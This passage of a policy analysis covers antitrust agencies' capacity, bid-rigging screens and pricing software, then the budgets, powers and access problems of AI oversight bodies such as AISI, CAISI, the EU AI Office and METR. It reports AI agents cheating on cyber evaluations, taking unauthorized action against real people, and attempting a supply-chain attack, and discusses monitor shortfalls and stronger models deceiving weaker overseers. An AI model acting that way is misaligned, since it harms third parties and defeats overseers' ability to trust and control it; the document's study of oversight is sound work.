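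A federal court in Texas struck down the form in February 2026. According to the App Association, the court found that the FTC had exceeded its authority and that the rule was "arbitrary and capricious." An appeals court refused to suspend the ruling while the FTC appealed, so the agencies went back to the earlier form, which they consider inadequate for modern mergers. In March they asked the public for ideas about a replacement.

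It's unclear how much the expanded form helped while it lasted. The share of deals that led to a second request fell from 3.0 percent in fiscal 2024 to 2.1 percent in fiscal 2025. The form may have helped reviewers resolve doubts early, but it was in force for less than eight months of the year, and a new administration with a friendlier view of mergers took over in January.

### How long reviews take

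Akin Gump's *Transparency In Merger Enforcement* (2026) uses company disclosures and agency statements to estimate how long second-request investigations last. The average peaked at 13.1 months in the third quarter of 2025 and fell to 9.1 months in the first half of 2026. The Justice Department averaged 8.0 months and the FTC 10.4. Dechert, another law firm, found an average of 12.3 months for 2025, compared with 8.1 months between 2011 and 2016.

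Both firms represent merging companies, which benefit from pressure for faster reviews. The 2026 figures are also based on few cases. Akin Gump's breakdown of outcomes for the half-year covers 16 investigations. Seven ended in settlements, and none ended in a lawsuit to block the deal.

Akin Gump credits the fall mainly to the new administration's policies, including its willingness to settle, and doesn't mention AI. AI may have helped companies comply faster, but nobody seems to have measured this. The two statutory waiting periods add up to only two months, so companies spend most of a nine-month investigation complying or negotiating with the agency. Policy changes can therefore shorten reviews a lot, even without new software. A shorter review isn't necessarily better, since an agency can also save time by overlooking a problem.

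### More data for about the same number of cases

Judging by the official counts, the agencies seem able to handle only a limited number of full investigations. The last column covers everything the Antitrust Division reviewed, including criminal cases and lawsuits against companies such as Google and Apple.

| Fiscal year | Deals reported | Second requests | Data reviewed by the Antitrust Division |
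|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,832 | 54 | |
| 2020 | 1,637 | 48 | |
| 2021 | 3,520 | 66 | |
| 2022 | 3,152 | 47 | 158 terabytes |
| 2023 | 1,805 | 37 | 146 terabytes |
| 2024 | 2,031 | 59 | 291 terabytes |
| 2025 | 2,006 | 41 | 343 terabytes |

Between 2020 and 2021, the number of deals more than doubled, but second requests rose by only 38 percent. Some of the additional deals were presumably harmless, but the agencies may have let through others that they would have investigated in a quieter year. Letting deals through doesn't create a queue like the one at a patent office, so the damage from overload is harder to see.

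Between 2022 and 2025, the number of deals fell by more than a third while the amount of data more than doubled. This fits the arms race that some people expect from cheap AI labor, but big monopoly cases and growth in chat messages and cloud storage could also explain it. The figures also don't show how much of the data was padding.

Budgets have not kept up with the data. The Antitrust Division received $233 million in fiscal 2025 and about $245 million in 2026, and has requested almost the same amount for 2027, which would fund 776 positions, including 434 attorneys. The Federal Trade Commission's budget was cut from $425.7 million in 2025 to $383.6 million in 2026, and the agency has requested $426.7 million for 2027, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. About half of the FTC's money and 600 of its 1,183 positions go to competition, and the rest go to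 consumer protection. In fiscal 2025, the two agencies together had less than two cents for antitrust work for every $100 of deals reported to them.

Antitrust enforcers may get more money. Steptoe's *Antitrust Lawyer Migrations* reports that a House subcommittee backed $313 million for the Justice Department's antitrust division, though the number of federal antitrust lawyers has fallen. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026), a news service on regulation, that the commission needed its increase for expensive lawsuits and to hire economists, lawyers and paralegals. The commission was seeking money for staff even though AI was supposed to be making their work cheaper. MLex's *Calif. DOJ wants to add 16 limited-term positions to antitrust staff* reports that California asked for $4.1 million to take on complex cases because federal enforcement had declined.

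### The agencies' own tools

Competition agencies also look for cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree on prices or on who will win a contract. A *screen* is a statistical test of bids or prices for signs of a cartel. Honest bidders have different costs, so their bids usually spread out. In a rigged tender, the chosen winner bids high and the others bid slightly higher to make the tender look competitive.

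For example, four honest companies might bid $1.00 million, $1.08 million, $1.19 million and $1.30 million to repave a road. A cartel might bid $1.20 million, $1.25 million, $1.26 million and $1.27 million. One common screen uses the *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation of the bids divided by their average. It is about 11 percent for the honest bids and 2.5 percent for the rigged ones. The cartel also leaves a suspicious gap of $50,000 between the winner and the runner-up, while only $10,000 separates each losing bid from the next.

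A screen can check every tender at almost no cost, but the agency then has to investigate the tenders it flags. Suppose 200 of 10,000 tenders are rigged, and a screen catches 80 percent of those but also flags 10 percent of the honest ones. It flags 1,140 tenders, of which 980 are honest. The Antitrust Division has about 180 criminal investigations open at a time, so it could not look closely at all of them. Several suspicious tenders involving the same companies would make a much better lead than a single one. Even then, bids that are close together don't prove an agreement, and a cartel that knows about the screen can spread out its bids.

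Saran (2025) argues in *Antitrust in the AI Era* that AI can find collusion better than older methods and that a small, highly skilled team would be enough. He points to the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which set up a data unit that uses machine learning in investigations. But a published count of cartels that screening tools detected first is hard to find for the US, the UK or the EU. Without one, people outside the agencies can't tell how well the tools work.

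The Justice Department does publish results for its Procurement Collusion Strike Force, which looks for crimes in public contracting. Since 2019, the Strike Force has opened more than 195 criminal investigations and, together with the Antitrust Division, has prosecuted over 75 companies and people in cases involving more than $615 million in contracts and kickbacks. The figures don't separate cases that began with data from those that began with a tip. Tips can cost very little to obtain. The division began offering rewards to whistleblowers in 2025, and the program's first case came from a whistleblower who exposed a $16 million conspiracy in used-car auctions.

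Screens could still encourage people to confess. Under the division's leniency policy, a cartel member that reports the others can avoid prosecution, and the division has relied on such reports for most of its larger international cases. If companies believe that software may soon expose them, each has more reason to report first. A screen could therefore be worth its cost even if it never supplies evidence for a case, as long as companies take the threat seriously.

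Document analysis has even fewer public results. Wilts (2026), in *US DOJ using AI to detect anticompetitive conduct, official says*, reports that in May an official said the department was using AI to detect and investigate violations. In its budget request, the division says only that it is developing an AI plan and testing new tools. ComplexDiscovery, in *DOJ Antitrust Division’s reported AI use raises the eDiscovery bar*, expects companies to demand the error rates of any government model that scores their documents. The division would then face the same questions about its software that requesting parties ask about TAR.

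Better reading is also of limited help in merger cases, which depend on predicting a merger's effects. In November 2024 the UK authority provisionally found that a merger between two business travel companies, American Express Global Business Travel and CWT, would harm competition. Three months later it reversed that view, after concluding that CWT was a weaker competitor than it had thought and that rivals were stronger. AI might have helped it gather the evidence sooner, but someone would still have had to judge how customers and rivals would react.

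### When software sets the price

Companies increasingly let software set or recommend their prices, which gives agencies a new kind of conduct to look for. The best-known US case concerns RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents. The Justice Department alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private rent information and used its recommendations to avoid competing. In November 2025, RealPage and the department proposed a settlement that would bar the software from training on private data less than 12 months old and from using competitors' private data in real time. A court-appointed monitor would check compliance. A judge was still reviewing the settlement in May 2026.

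Software can also keep prices high without anyone sharing secrets. A landlord with 100 apartments might charge $2,000 a month and have 10 empty, for a monthly income of $180,000. If the landlord cuts the rent to $1,900 and fills the building, income rises to $190,000. But if a rival's software matches the cut within minutes, no new tenants come, and income falls to $171,000. If both landlords expect this, neither cuts the rent, and tenants pay more even though the landlords never agreed on anything.

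US law generally prohibits agreements between competitors, and high prices alone don't prove one. Morgan Lewis (2026) reports that in August 2025 a federal appeals court, in *Gibson v. Cendyn*, ruled for hotels that had independently licensed the same pricing software, which didn't share their confidential information. Redesigning a product to rely on public prices is therefore a fairly clear way for a company to avoid RealPage's problems. An agency could use screening to find every market with suspiciously high prices and still have no case in many of them.

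Pricing software leaves better records than a secret meeting between competitors. Investigators can ask for its training data, settings, earlier versions and logs, and might rerun it on altered data to see whether a competitor's private information raises the recommended price. But the Antitrust Division needs people who can run such tests, and it has only 49 positions for all its information technology.

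Legislators can also change what counts as a violation. California's new rules on pricing algorithms took effect in January 2026 and apply across industries, while Connecticut and New York passed narrower laws on rental housing. Germany's competition authority took a different approach in February 2026, when it banned Amazon's tools for controlling the prices of independent sellers on its site and ordered the company to give up €59 million. Because the case concerned one powerful company's treatment of its sellers, the authority did not need to find an agreement between competitors.

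## Auditing frontier AI developers: staff, access and legal power

An antitrust agency with too few lawyers can still use a second request to require merging companies to provide more information. Most public bodies that test frontier AI models can't compel developers to provide anything. Cheap AI labor could help these bodies learn more from the models they receive, but it can't give them the power to demand access to future models.

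### Budgets and powers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research directorate of the government's science department. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. The Trump administration recently renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but the old name is still common. The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

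| | AISI (UK) | CAISI (US) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | About $80 million to $90 million | $10 million, plus $5 million from a loan in 2026 | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Staff | More than three times CAISI's | Small | More than 125 in 2025, for all its work |
| What it may demand | Nothing | Nothing | Documents, information and access to models |
| What it may block | Nothing | Nothing | Sale or use of a model in the EU |
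| Developers' cooperation | Voluntary | Voluntary | Compulsory for models on the EU market |

Two articles compare the budgets of AISI and CAISI differently. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, gives CAISI's allocation as $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from the AI news publication Transformer, adds half of a two-year loan to CAISI's allocation and reports that AISI has almost six times as much. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million (about $161 million) for AISI. If AISI spent that over three years, its annual budget would rise by roughly two-thirds.

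Developers spend far more. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025) that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024. That is 500 times CAISI's current allocation and around 60 times AISI's budget, and it excludes salaries and other developers' spending. In the October announcement, OpenAI and Anthropic promised up to £200 million in free use of their models to a new British laboratory that will watch for biological threats. That is more than the government was adding to AISI's budget, though the credits cost the companies less than their face value.

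The AI Office has the strongest powers on paper. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand a developer's documents and test a model itself or appoint independent experts to test it, with access to the source code if necessary. It can order the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. These powers took effect only in August 2026, so there is little experience of their use. Far fewer than 125 of the office's staff test models, because the staff also include lawyers and people who promote AI in industry.

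### CAISI's year

CAISI began 2026 with a small budget and a good reputation. Transformer reports that many people thought its technical staff were among the best in Washington. Over the following months, the administration took away much of its influence.

In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because Burns had worked at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. In May the Commerce Department deleted the part of its website describing CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head.

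The Associated Press independently reports that CAISI lost both directors and stopped publishing assessments, which Congress began asking about in August. The claim about the deleted web page relies on Transformer's account. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been getting requests to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings the industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money.

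CAISI also had little say in the year's biggest decisions about AI models. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to take its Mythos and Fable models offline. CAISI seems to have tested one of the models days earlier, but according to Transformer, the decision resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that by July officials were choosing which organizations could use new models, though a White House official denied that the government approved releases.

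AISI has no more legal power over developers than CAISI, but it has done better. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported some privately, so its testing wasn't necessarily worse. AISI also has allies elsewhere in government, including the UK's cybersecurity agency. Until September 2026, AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI. She then gave up both full-time jobs for personal reasons and took a smaller role, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

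AISI has also kept publishing. Its publication index, *Updates on AISI's work*, lists a September evaluation which found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. It also lists a July assessment, conducted with CAISI, of the Chinese model Kimi K3. So some of CAISI's work still reached the public through its British partner, although that work concerned a foreign company.

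### Seventeen days without new models

AISI's access to new models depends partly on the US government. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The stated reason was to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). According to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI.

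The administration changed its mind in October (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI regained access after 17 days, and concludes that it can no longer take early access for granted. The interruption was short, but a company could easily release a model in that time. No amount of extra staff or software at AISI would have prevented the interruption.

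The UK could pass a law requiring developers to submit their models, at least if they wanted to sell them in Britain. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) reports that ministers were struggling to agree on how far AI rules should go. Even a strict British law might not help if the US government forbade a developer to comply. The developer would then have to break one country's rules or stay out of the British market.

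### What cheap labor would fix

Testing an AI model involves a great deal of reading. An evaluator might give an AI agent 200 hacking tasks and let it attempt each one ten times, producing 2,000 transcripts of what the agent did. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so someone has to check the transcripts as well as the scores to confirm that the agent really solved the tasks. At 15 minutes per transcript, this would take one person 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. If AI read the transcripts first and passed on the most doubtful 5 percent, that person would need only 25 hours.

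This kind of saving would help CAISI most, because it has less than a third of AISI's staff. It would also suit both bodies better than it suits the IRS, which still needs examiners to argue with taxpayers after the software finds something. Much of an evaluator's job is finding out what a model can do, which doesn't require the developer to agree with the result.

Evaluators must also pay for computing. AISI found that agents can solve harder tasks when evaluators let them use more computing, so a test with a low limit can make a model look less capable than it is. If a thorough test needs ten times as much computing, the computing bill rises about tenfold, even if staff work no extra hours. AISI has released optstop, a program that ends a test once the result is precise enough. That saves money, but a richer evaluator can still test more. A developer could offer free computing, but an overseer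 that depended on it might hesitate to displease the developer.

Some of the work is also too risky to hand to AI without close supervision. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. AISI later published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a software supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that others will install. AISI has since changed its security and acknowledges that more work remains. An evaluator that used AI to run five times as many tests would risk five times as many such accidents unless its security also improved.

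CAISI's main problems in 2026 were that it could not publish its test results or count on anyone in government to act on them. It still had skilled people testing models, but drafting reports faster would only have given it more that it could not publish. AISI's better record suggests that money and staff matter when officials listen, but an under-resourced overseer also needs officials who want to know what it finds.

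### What METR saw and readers didn't

Some of the most useful evidence about a developer exists only inside the company. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, used internal data that Anthropic gave it for a November 2026 report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. It also said that Anthropic's own August risk report had understated the acceleration.

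Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but it also suits Anthropic's commercial interests. The redactions don't make METR's estimate less accurate, since METR had seen the evidence, but readers have to trust METR about the most important part of it.

A public overseer could solve this problem more easily than METR can. Tax authorities read millions of confidential returns without publishing them, and a regulator could likewise read an unredacted assessment that competitors never see. Khan (2026) proposes something similar in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, commenting on OpenAI's plan for federal regulation. Under OpenAI's plan, a developer would write its own safety framework, report on how it followed that framework, and decide what to redact. An outside auditor would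 check each year whether the developer had followed its framework, but not whether the report was complete. Khan suggests that developers also file a confidential, unredacted version with a regulator, and that someone have the authority to settle disputes about redactions. Software could compare the two versions in minutes, but the overseer would need access to both.

METR also needed Anthropic's permission. A developer that dislikes an evaluator's conclusions can refuse access the next time, which might tempt evaluators to be gentle. METR's criticism of the August report suggests it wasn't too gentle in this case. Other evaluators may be less willing to risk losing access, especially if they get most of their work from a few developers.

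### When time runs out

OpenAI's plan would require CAISI to evaluate new models before release. But CAISI could not block a model, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could release the model without the evaluation. Khan points out that the requirement therefore constrains developers only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to evaluate their models on time. An antitrust agency, by contrast, can still sue after missing its deadline.

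Suppose the deadline is 30 days. CAISI spends 8 days arranging secure access to the model, 10 days running tests, and 20 days reading transcripts and writing its report. That adds up to 38 days, so the developer can release the model before CAISI finishes. If cheap AI labor cuts the reading and writing to 4 days, CAISI finishes in 22 days, before the developer can release the model.

But if the developer takes 21 days to provide working access instead of 8, the evaluation takes 35 days and CAISI misses the deadline again. Congress could prevent this by counting the time limit from the day CAISI has everything it needs. The evaluation would then take 14 days, and a developer that provided access late would only postpone its own release.

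CAISI would also have to handle several models at once. If four developers released models in the same month and CAISI had two teams, it might test only two of the models. AI could let each team test a second model, but developers that use AI to speed up their own research may also release models more often. If the number of releases doubled, CAISI would need to test twice as many models to cover the same share.

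Khan notes that there is no agreed test for some risks, including loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would develop test methods with the companies it evaluates. That would be quicker than starting alone, since the companies have the models and much of the talent, but it would also let them influence the tests they have to pass.

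### Approval, inspectors and liability

As of early December 2026, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI before it. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). None would override stricter state laws, which matters because California, New York and Illinois have already enacted rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

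| | Who tests | Approval before release | Other main features |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | Not required | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Required | A licensing system for advanced models |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | No general license, but models must meet government standards | Liability for harm to third parties; limits on the pace of progress |
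| EU AI Act (in force) | Developers, with the Commission able to run its own tests | Not required | Fines, restrictions and recalls |

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act requires the least. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original July version, which based its requirements on a developer's size, included independent audits and incident reports, and would have set uniform national rules. Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place but has no binding federal safety standards, so an auditor might find a serious weakness without finding a violation.

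Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A slow evaluation would therefore delay the release, whereas OpenAI's plan lets the developer release its model if the evaluation is slow. Under MONITOR, developers would have a strong reason to want a well-staffed regulator. OpenAI has already asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to the Associated Press.

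Developers would also have a strong reason to press for quick approvals, since each month of delay could cost them a great deal of revenue. They would complain loudly about delays, while the people a bad model would later harm would have no way of knowing they should complain. An overworked licensing office might therefore approve too much, like the hurried patent examiners Frakes and Wasserman studied. A license requirement protects the public when the office runs out of time to review a model, but not when it gives in to pressure to approve one.

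The SAFE AI Act goes furthest on access. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or even used them internally, so regulators would no longer depend on developers to tell them about internal models. Cheap AI labor would also become much more useful to the overseer, because an evaluator with access to a company's logs could have AI search all of them, much as the IRS can run software on every return it holds.

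Placing evaluators inside AI companies would cost more than CAISI can afford now. Suppose the government placed six in each of five companies. At about $315,000 each, the Antitrust Division's average cost per position, those 30 people would cost almost $9.5 million a year, nearly all of CAISI's regular allocation. Good AI researchers would probably cost more. Transformer reports that a House budget ceiling limited one bill to $20 million for CAISI, though lawmakers had earlier drafted another that would authorize $100 million. Evaluators who work in the same company for years may also start to think like its employees, so the government would have to rotate them between companies.

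The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. Liability doesn't require a large agency, because the people harmed bring the cases. But they would need to show which model acted and what it did, often from records that only the developer has, and they would face the problems that weaker parties have in discovery. Liability also applies only after the harm, which is too late if a disaster causes more damage than the developer can pay for. The law would also need to specify who pays when a model harms someone during an outside evaluation, as happened at AISI, because few evaluators would agree to run dangerous tests if they might have to pay.

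The SAFE AI Act is so far the only one of the three with support from both parties, though only one Republican backs it. It would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve and require a certain level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would not apply for 18 months. If METR's estimate is right and the pace holds, Anthropic's models could improve as much in those 18 months as they would have in three years at the earlier rate.

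Europe's approach resembles tax enforcement more than licensing. A developer can release a model without permission, and the Commission can investigate afterwards and order changes. This needs fewer staff than approving every model, because the AI Office can choose its cases. It suits risks that appear gradually and that a recall can stop. It is much less suitable once a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) are public, because nobody can recall every copy.

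### When private auditors help

Congress and the White House both seem inclined to rely on private auditors. Hashim and colleagues report that a new White House group, the Super Intelligence Force, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. FRONTIER and MONITOR would both depend on independent verification organizations. Transformer describes another draft bill that would have CAISI license the auditors but would not require developers to follow the auditors' recommendations.

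Private auditors can grow faster than a government office and pay higher salaries. In the UK, Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to set requirements for testing AI in sensitive uses such as critical infrastructure, and they want the national accreditation service to certify firms that meet them. AISI already gives away Inspect, a testing program that several other countries' institutes use, so new firms wouldn't have to build their own. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching AISI's technical staff, and building up an auditing industry could do that.

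The case for private auditors is weaker when there are few companies to audit. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers and thinks a government team might be faster to set up and more independent than a new private industry. The government also has classified intelligence, secure computing and weapons expertise that private firms can't easily match. It lacks model access and some of the necessary skills, but a law could provide the access and a larger budget could pay for some of the skills. No government office could audit all of the thousands of ordinary companies that use AI in hospitals or banks, so private auditors make more sense there.

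Private auditors and a public body can also work together. Suppose private firms audit 40 models in a year, 10 of them carelessly. If a public body fully repeats 4 audits chosen at random, it has about a 70 percent chance of picking at least one of the careless ones. Auditors who could lose their license would have good reason to be careful, and the public body would do only a tenth of the testing. The public body would still need the right to see everything the auditor saw. It could not have repeated METR's assessment of Anthropic from the published version alone.

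A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can also replace one that finds too much. A regulator could instead assign auditors from a licensed list and charge developers for them, as courts can do with neutral experts. This would cost taxpayers little, but the regulator would need enough skilled people of its own to judge whether an audit was careful.

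## Auditing frontier AI developers: when the audited company has the better model

An auditor who receives every document still has to understand them, and often needs AI to get through them. Merging companies and antitrust agencies can buy much the same software for this, but a frontier AI developer builds its own models, uses each new one before outsiders can, and may also supply the auditor's. How much this advantage matters depends on the size of the capability gap and on what the auditor is trying to do.

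### How far behind the overseer is

Most of Anthropic's employees could use an early version of its Mythos model from late February 2026. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, its *System Card* (2026) reported a "striking leap" in benchmark scores. The public got a comparable model, Fable 5, on June 9, about three and a half months after the employees did.

Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* uses a METR chart to estimate the usual gap between a developer's best internal and best public models. Between late February and late September, Anthropic's best internal model scored an average of about 5 points higher than its best public one on the company's own capability index. Epoch AI, which runs a similar index, found that 8 points corresponded to about four months of progress, so 5 points would be roughly two and a half months. The conversion is rough because the two indices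 differ, and the estimate covers only one developer.

A lag of a few months matters more when models improve sharply during it. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes an OpenAI manager who called Astra probably the company's biggest competitive advantage before its release. The manager said productivity rose so much that OpenAI brought some plans forward by six months.

An overseer that doesn't want to depend on a developer can use an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of the best open-weight models as the time since a public proprietary model first reached the same score. On December 3, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These lags grow by a day each day until someone releases a better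 open-weight model.

Adding Anthropic's internal lead gives a rough idea of an overseer's options.

| Model the overseer uses | Months behind the developer's best internal model | Who could take it away |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's internal model | 0 | The developer or a government |
| Best public model | 2 to 3 | The supplier or a government |
| Best open-weight model (Chinese) | 5 to 6 | The overseer's own government |
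| Best American open-weight model | 8 to 9 | The overseer's own government |

The lag also varies by subject. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a longer lag in hacking ability, one of the main things safety institutes test. But many tasks don't need the best model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months on long tasks, but says both can handle tasks that would take a person less than eight hours.

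Good engineering can make up for some of the difference. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared models with minimal scaffolds to models with the best ones. A *scaffold* is a program that lets a model use tools and split up a task. In late 2024, a good scaffold raised the average success rate on a software test by almost 40 percent. Historically, new models with minimal scaffolds had failed to match even the best agent built on the previous generation of models. An overseer with last year's model and skilled engineers might therefore do better than its position in the table suggests. But developers can build scaffolds too, and AISI's latest tests showed the advantage from better scaffolds shrinking.

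### What the same money buys

OpenAI's median researcher uses more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, according to company figures that Liberty quotes. Giving 30 government evaluators $600 of AI a day for 250 working days would cost $4.5 million, nearly half of CAISI's regular yearly allocation. OpenAI pays only what it costs to run its own models. If that were half what outside customers pay, OpenAI would get twice as much work per dollar as the overseer, even with identical models.

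*The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) describes a lab's 36-hour research run, which used 31 million tokens (the units in which developers measure text) and would cost about $1,250 at list prices. A customer who used a $200 monthly subscription to its limit would get about 3 million tokens in the same time, so an overseer that gave its staff ordinary subscriptions would be at a serious disadvantage. But one position at the Antitrust Division costs about $1,250 per working day, so a public body could afford hundreds of such runs a year if it budgeted for them.

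Cheaper models could stretch that budget. In September, Mozilla found an open model that scored two points below Fable 5 on a general index and cost 30 percent as much. An overseer sorting a million log entries would probably do better by having the cheaper model read three times as much. It could then use the expensive model only for the few entries that seem suspicious.

### Renting from the company you audit

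Public bodies mostly rent their models, and the past year has shown that they can lose access to them. US agencies had to start dropping Anthropic's products after the president banned them, and AISI went 17 days without new models to test because of a White House request. If an overseer lost access to the models it uses to read transcripts, its audits of every other developer would slow down too.

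European overseers may also have to wait longer for new models. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between 2018 and May 2026, and found that some reached Europe late or not at all. The EU's AI Office can demand a model to evaluate it, but that doesn't necessarily let its staff use the model for their everyday work.

An overseer that rents a model may also get weaker answers than the named model would give. Mozilla notes that Fable 5 and OpenAI's Sol are deployed with fallbacks, so another model may answer some requests. Developers use such safeguards mainly for dangerous subjects, and an auditor checking a company's biological safety tests has to ask about those subjects. A public body would need an agreement that lifted the restrictions for its staff.

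Renting can also reveal the audit plan. If an overseer sends its questions and documents to the audited company's servers, the company might learn which incidents interest the overseer, unless a contract and technical controls prevent that. Running an open-weight model on the overseer's own computers avoids this. But the best open-weight model is Chinese, and Mozilla reports that the US government recently debated a ban on open-weight models before deciding against it.

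### Audit tasks that don't need the best model

Some of the most revealing checks are simple. In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it considered it plausible that it had passed that factor. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. An old model, or a person with a calculator, could have done this calculation if given the private version.

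METR's assessment of Anthropic took surprisingly little labor. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. At the Antitrust Division's average cost per position, that labor would cost less than $170,000. People with METR's skills would probably cost more, but a government could still easily afford such an assessment.

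Rerunning a developer's tests also requires access and computing power more than it requires a clever auditor. But old tests become less informative as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. If every new model passes a test, an overseer learns very little from repeating it, even perfectly. Someone has to design a harder test, and a better model may help with that.

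A modest model can sort a thousand incident reports by type, date and severity, and find any that the developer left out of its public summary. Explaining why an agent attempted an attack is harder, because the auditor has to compare several possible causes and perhaps run new experiments.

Even for simple checks, an auditor needs to tell the AI what to look for. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) found that nine AI monitors fell 30 to 49 percentage points short of the best decisions the available information allowed, with no detectable link between a model's general ability and its shortfall. The models did almost perfectly once the researchers told them what to compare, and a 20-line program could do the job as well. Nine models are too few to rule out a modest benefit from capability, but the result suggests an overseer with a weak model should first try writing better instructions.

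### Judging a safety argument

A developer may argue that a model is safe because it lacks some ability, because monitors would catch bad behavior, or because its training made bad behavior unlikely. Auditors then have to decide whether that argument holds. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that developers make few precise claims about the risk of losing control that an auditor could simply confirm or refute, because there are no settled ways to measure that risk.

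Some bad arguments still have flaws that auditors can find without a frontier model. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. METR criticized the size of a survey the report relied on, how Anthropic framed it and how coarse its questions were. A good statistician could have spotted these problems, and an AI model a few months old probably could have too.

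Other disagreements persist even when both sides have seen the same evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. METR later estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed, but says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain. A better model might help auditors think of an interpretation they had missed, but it can't supply evidence that nobody has collected.

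Auditors can also benefit from an AI assistant they don't fully trust. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people answer difficult questions with help from an unreliable chatbot. The assisted participants did much better than the chatbot alone or people working without it. But the chatbot was far weaker than today's models and wasn't trying to mislead anyone, so the result is only mildly encouraging for audits.

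### When the stronger model tries to fool the weaker one

The capability gap should matter most when the model under test is hiding something. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) measured how a weaker overseer's chances change in such cases. Language models played four games, with one side as the overseer and the other trying to defeat it.

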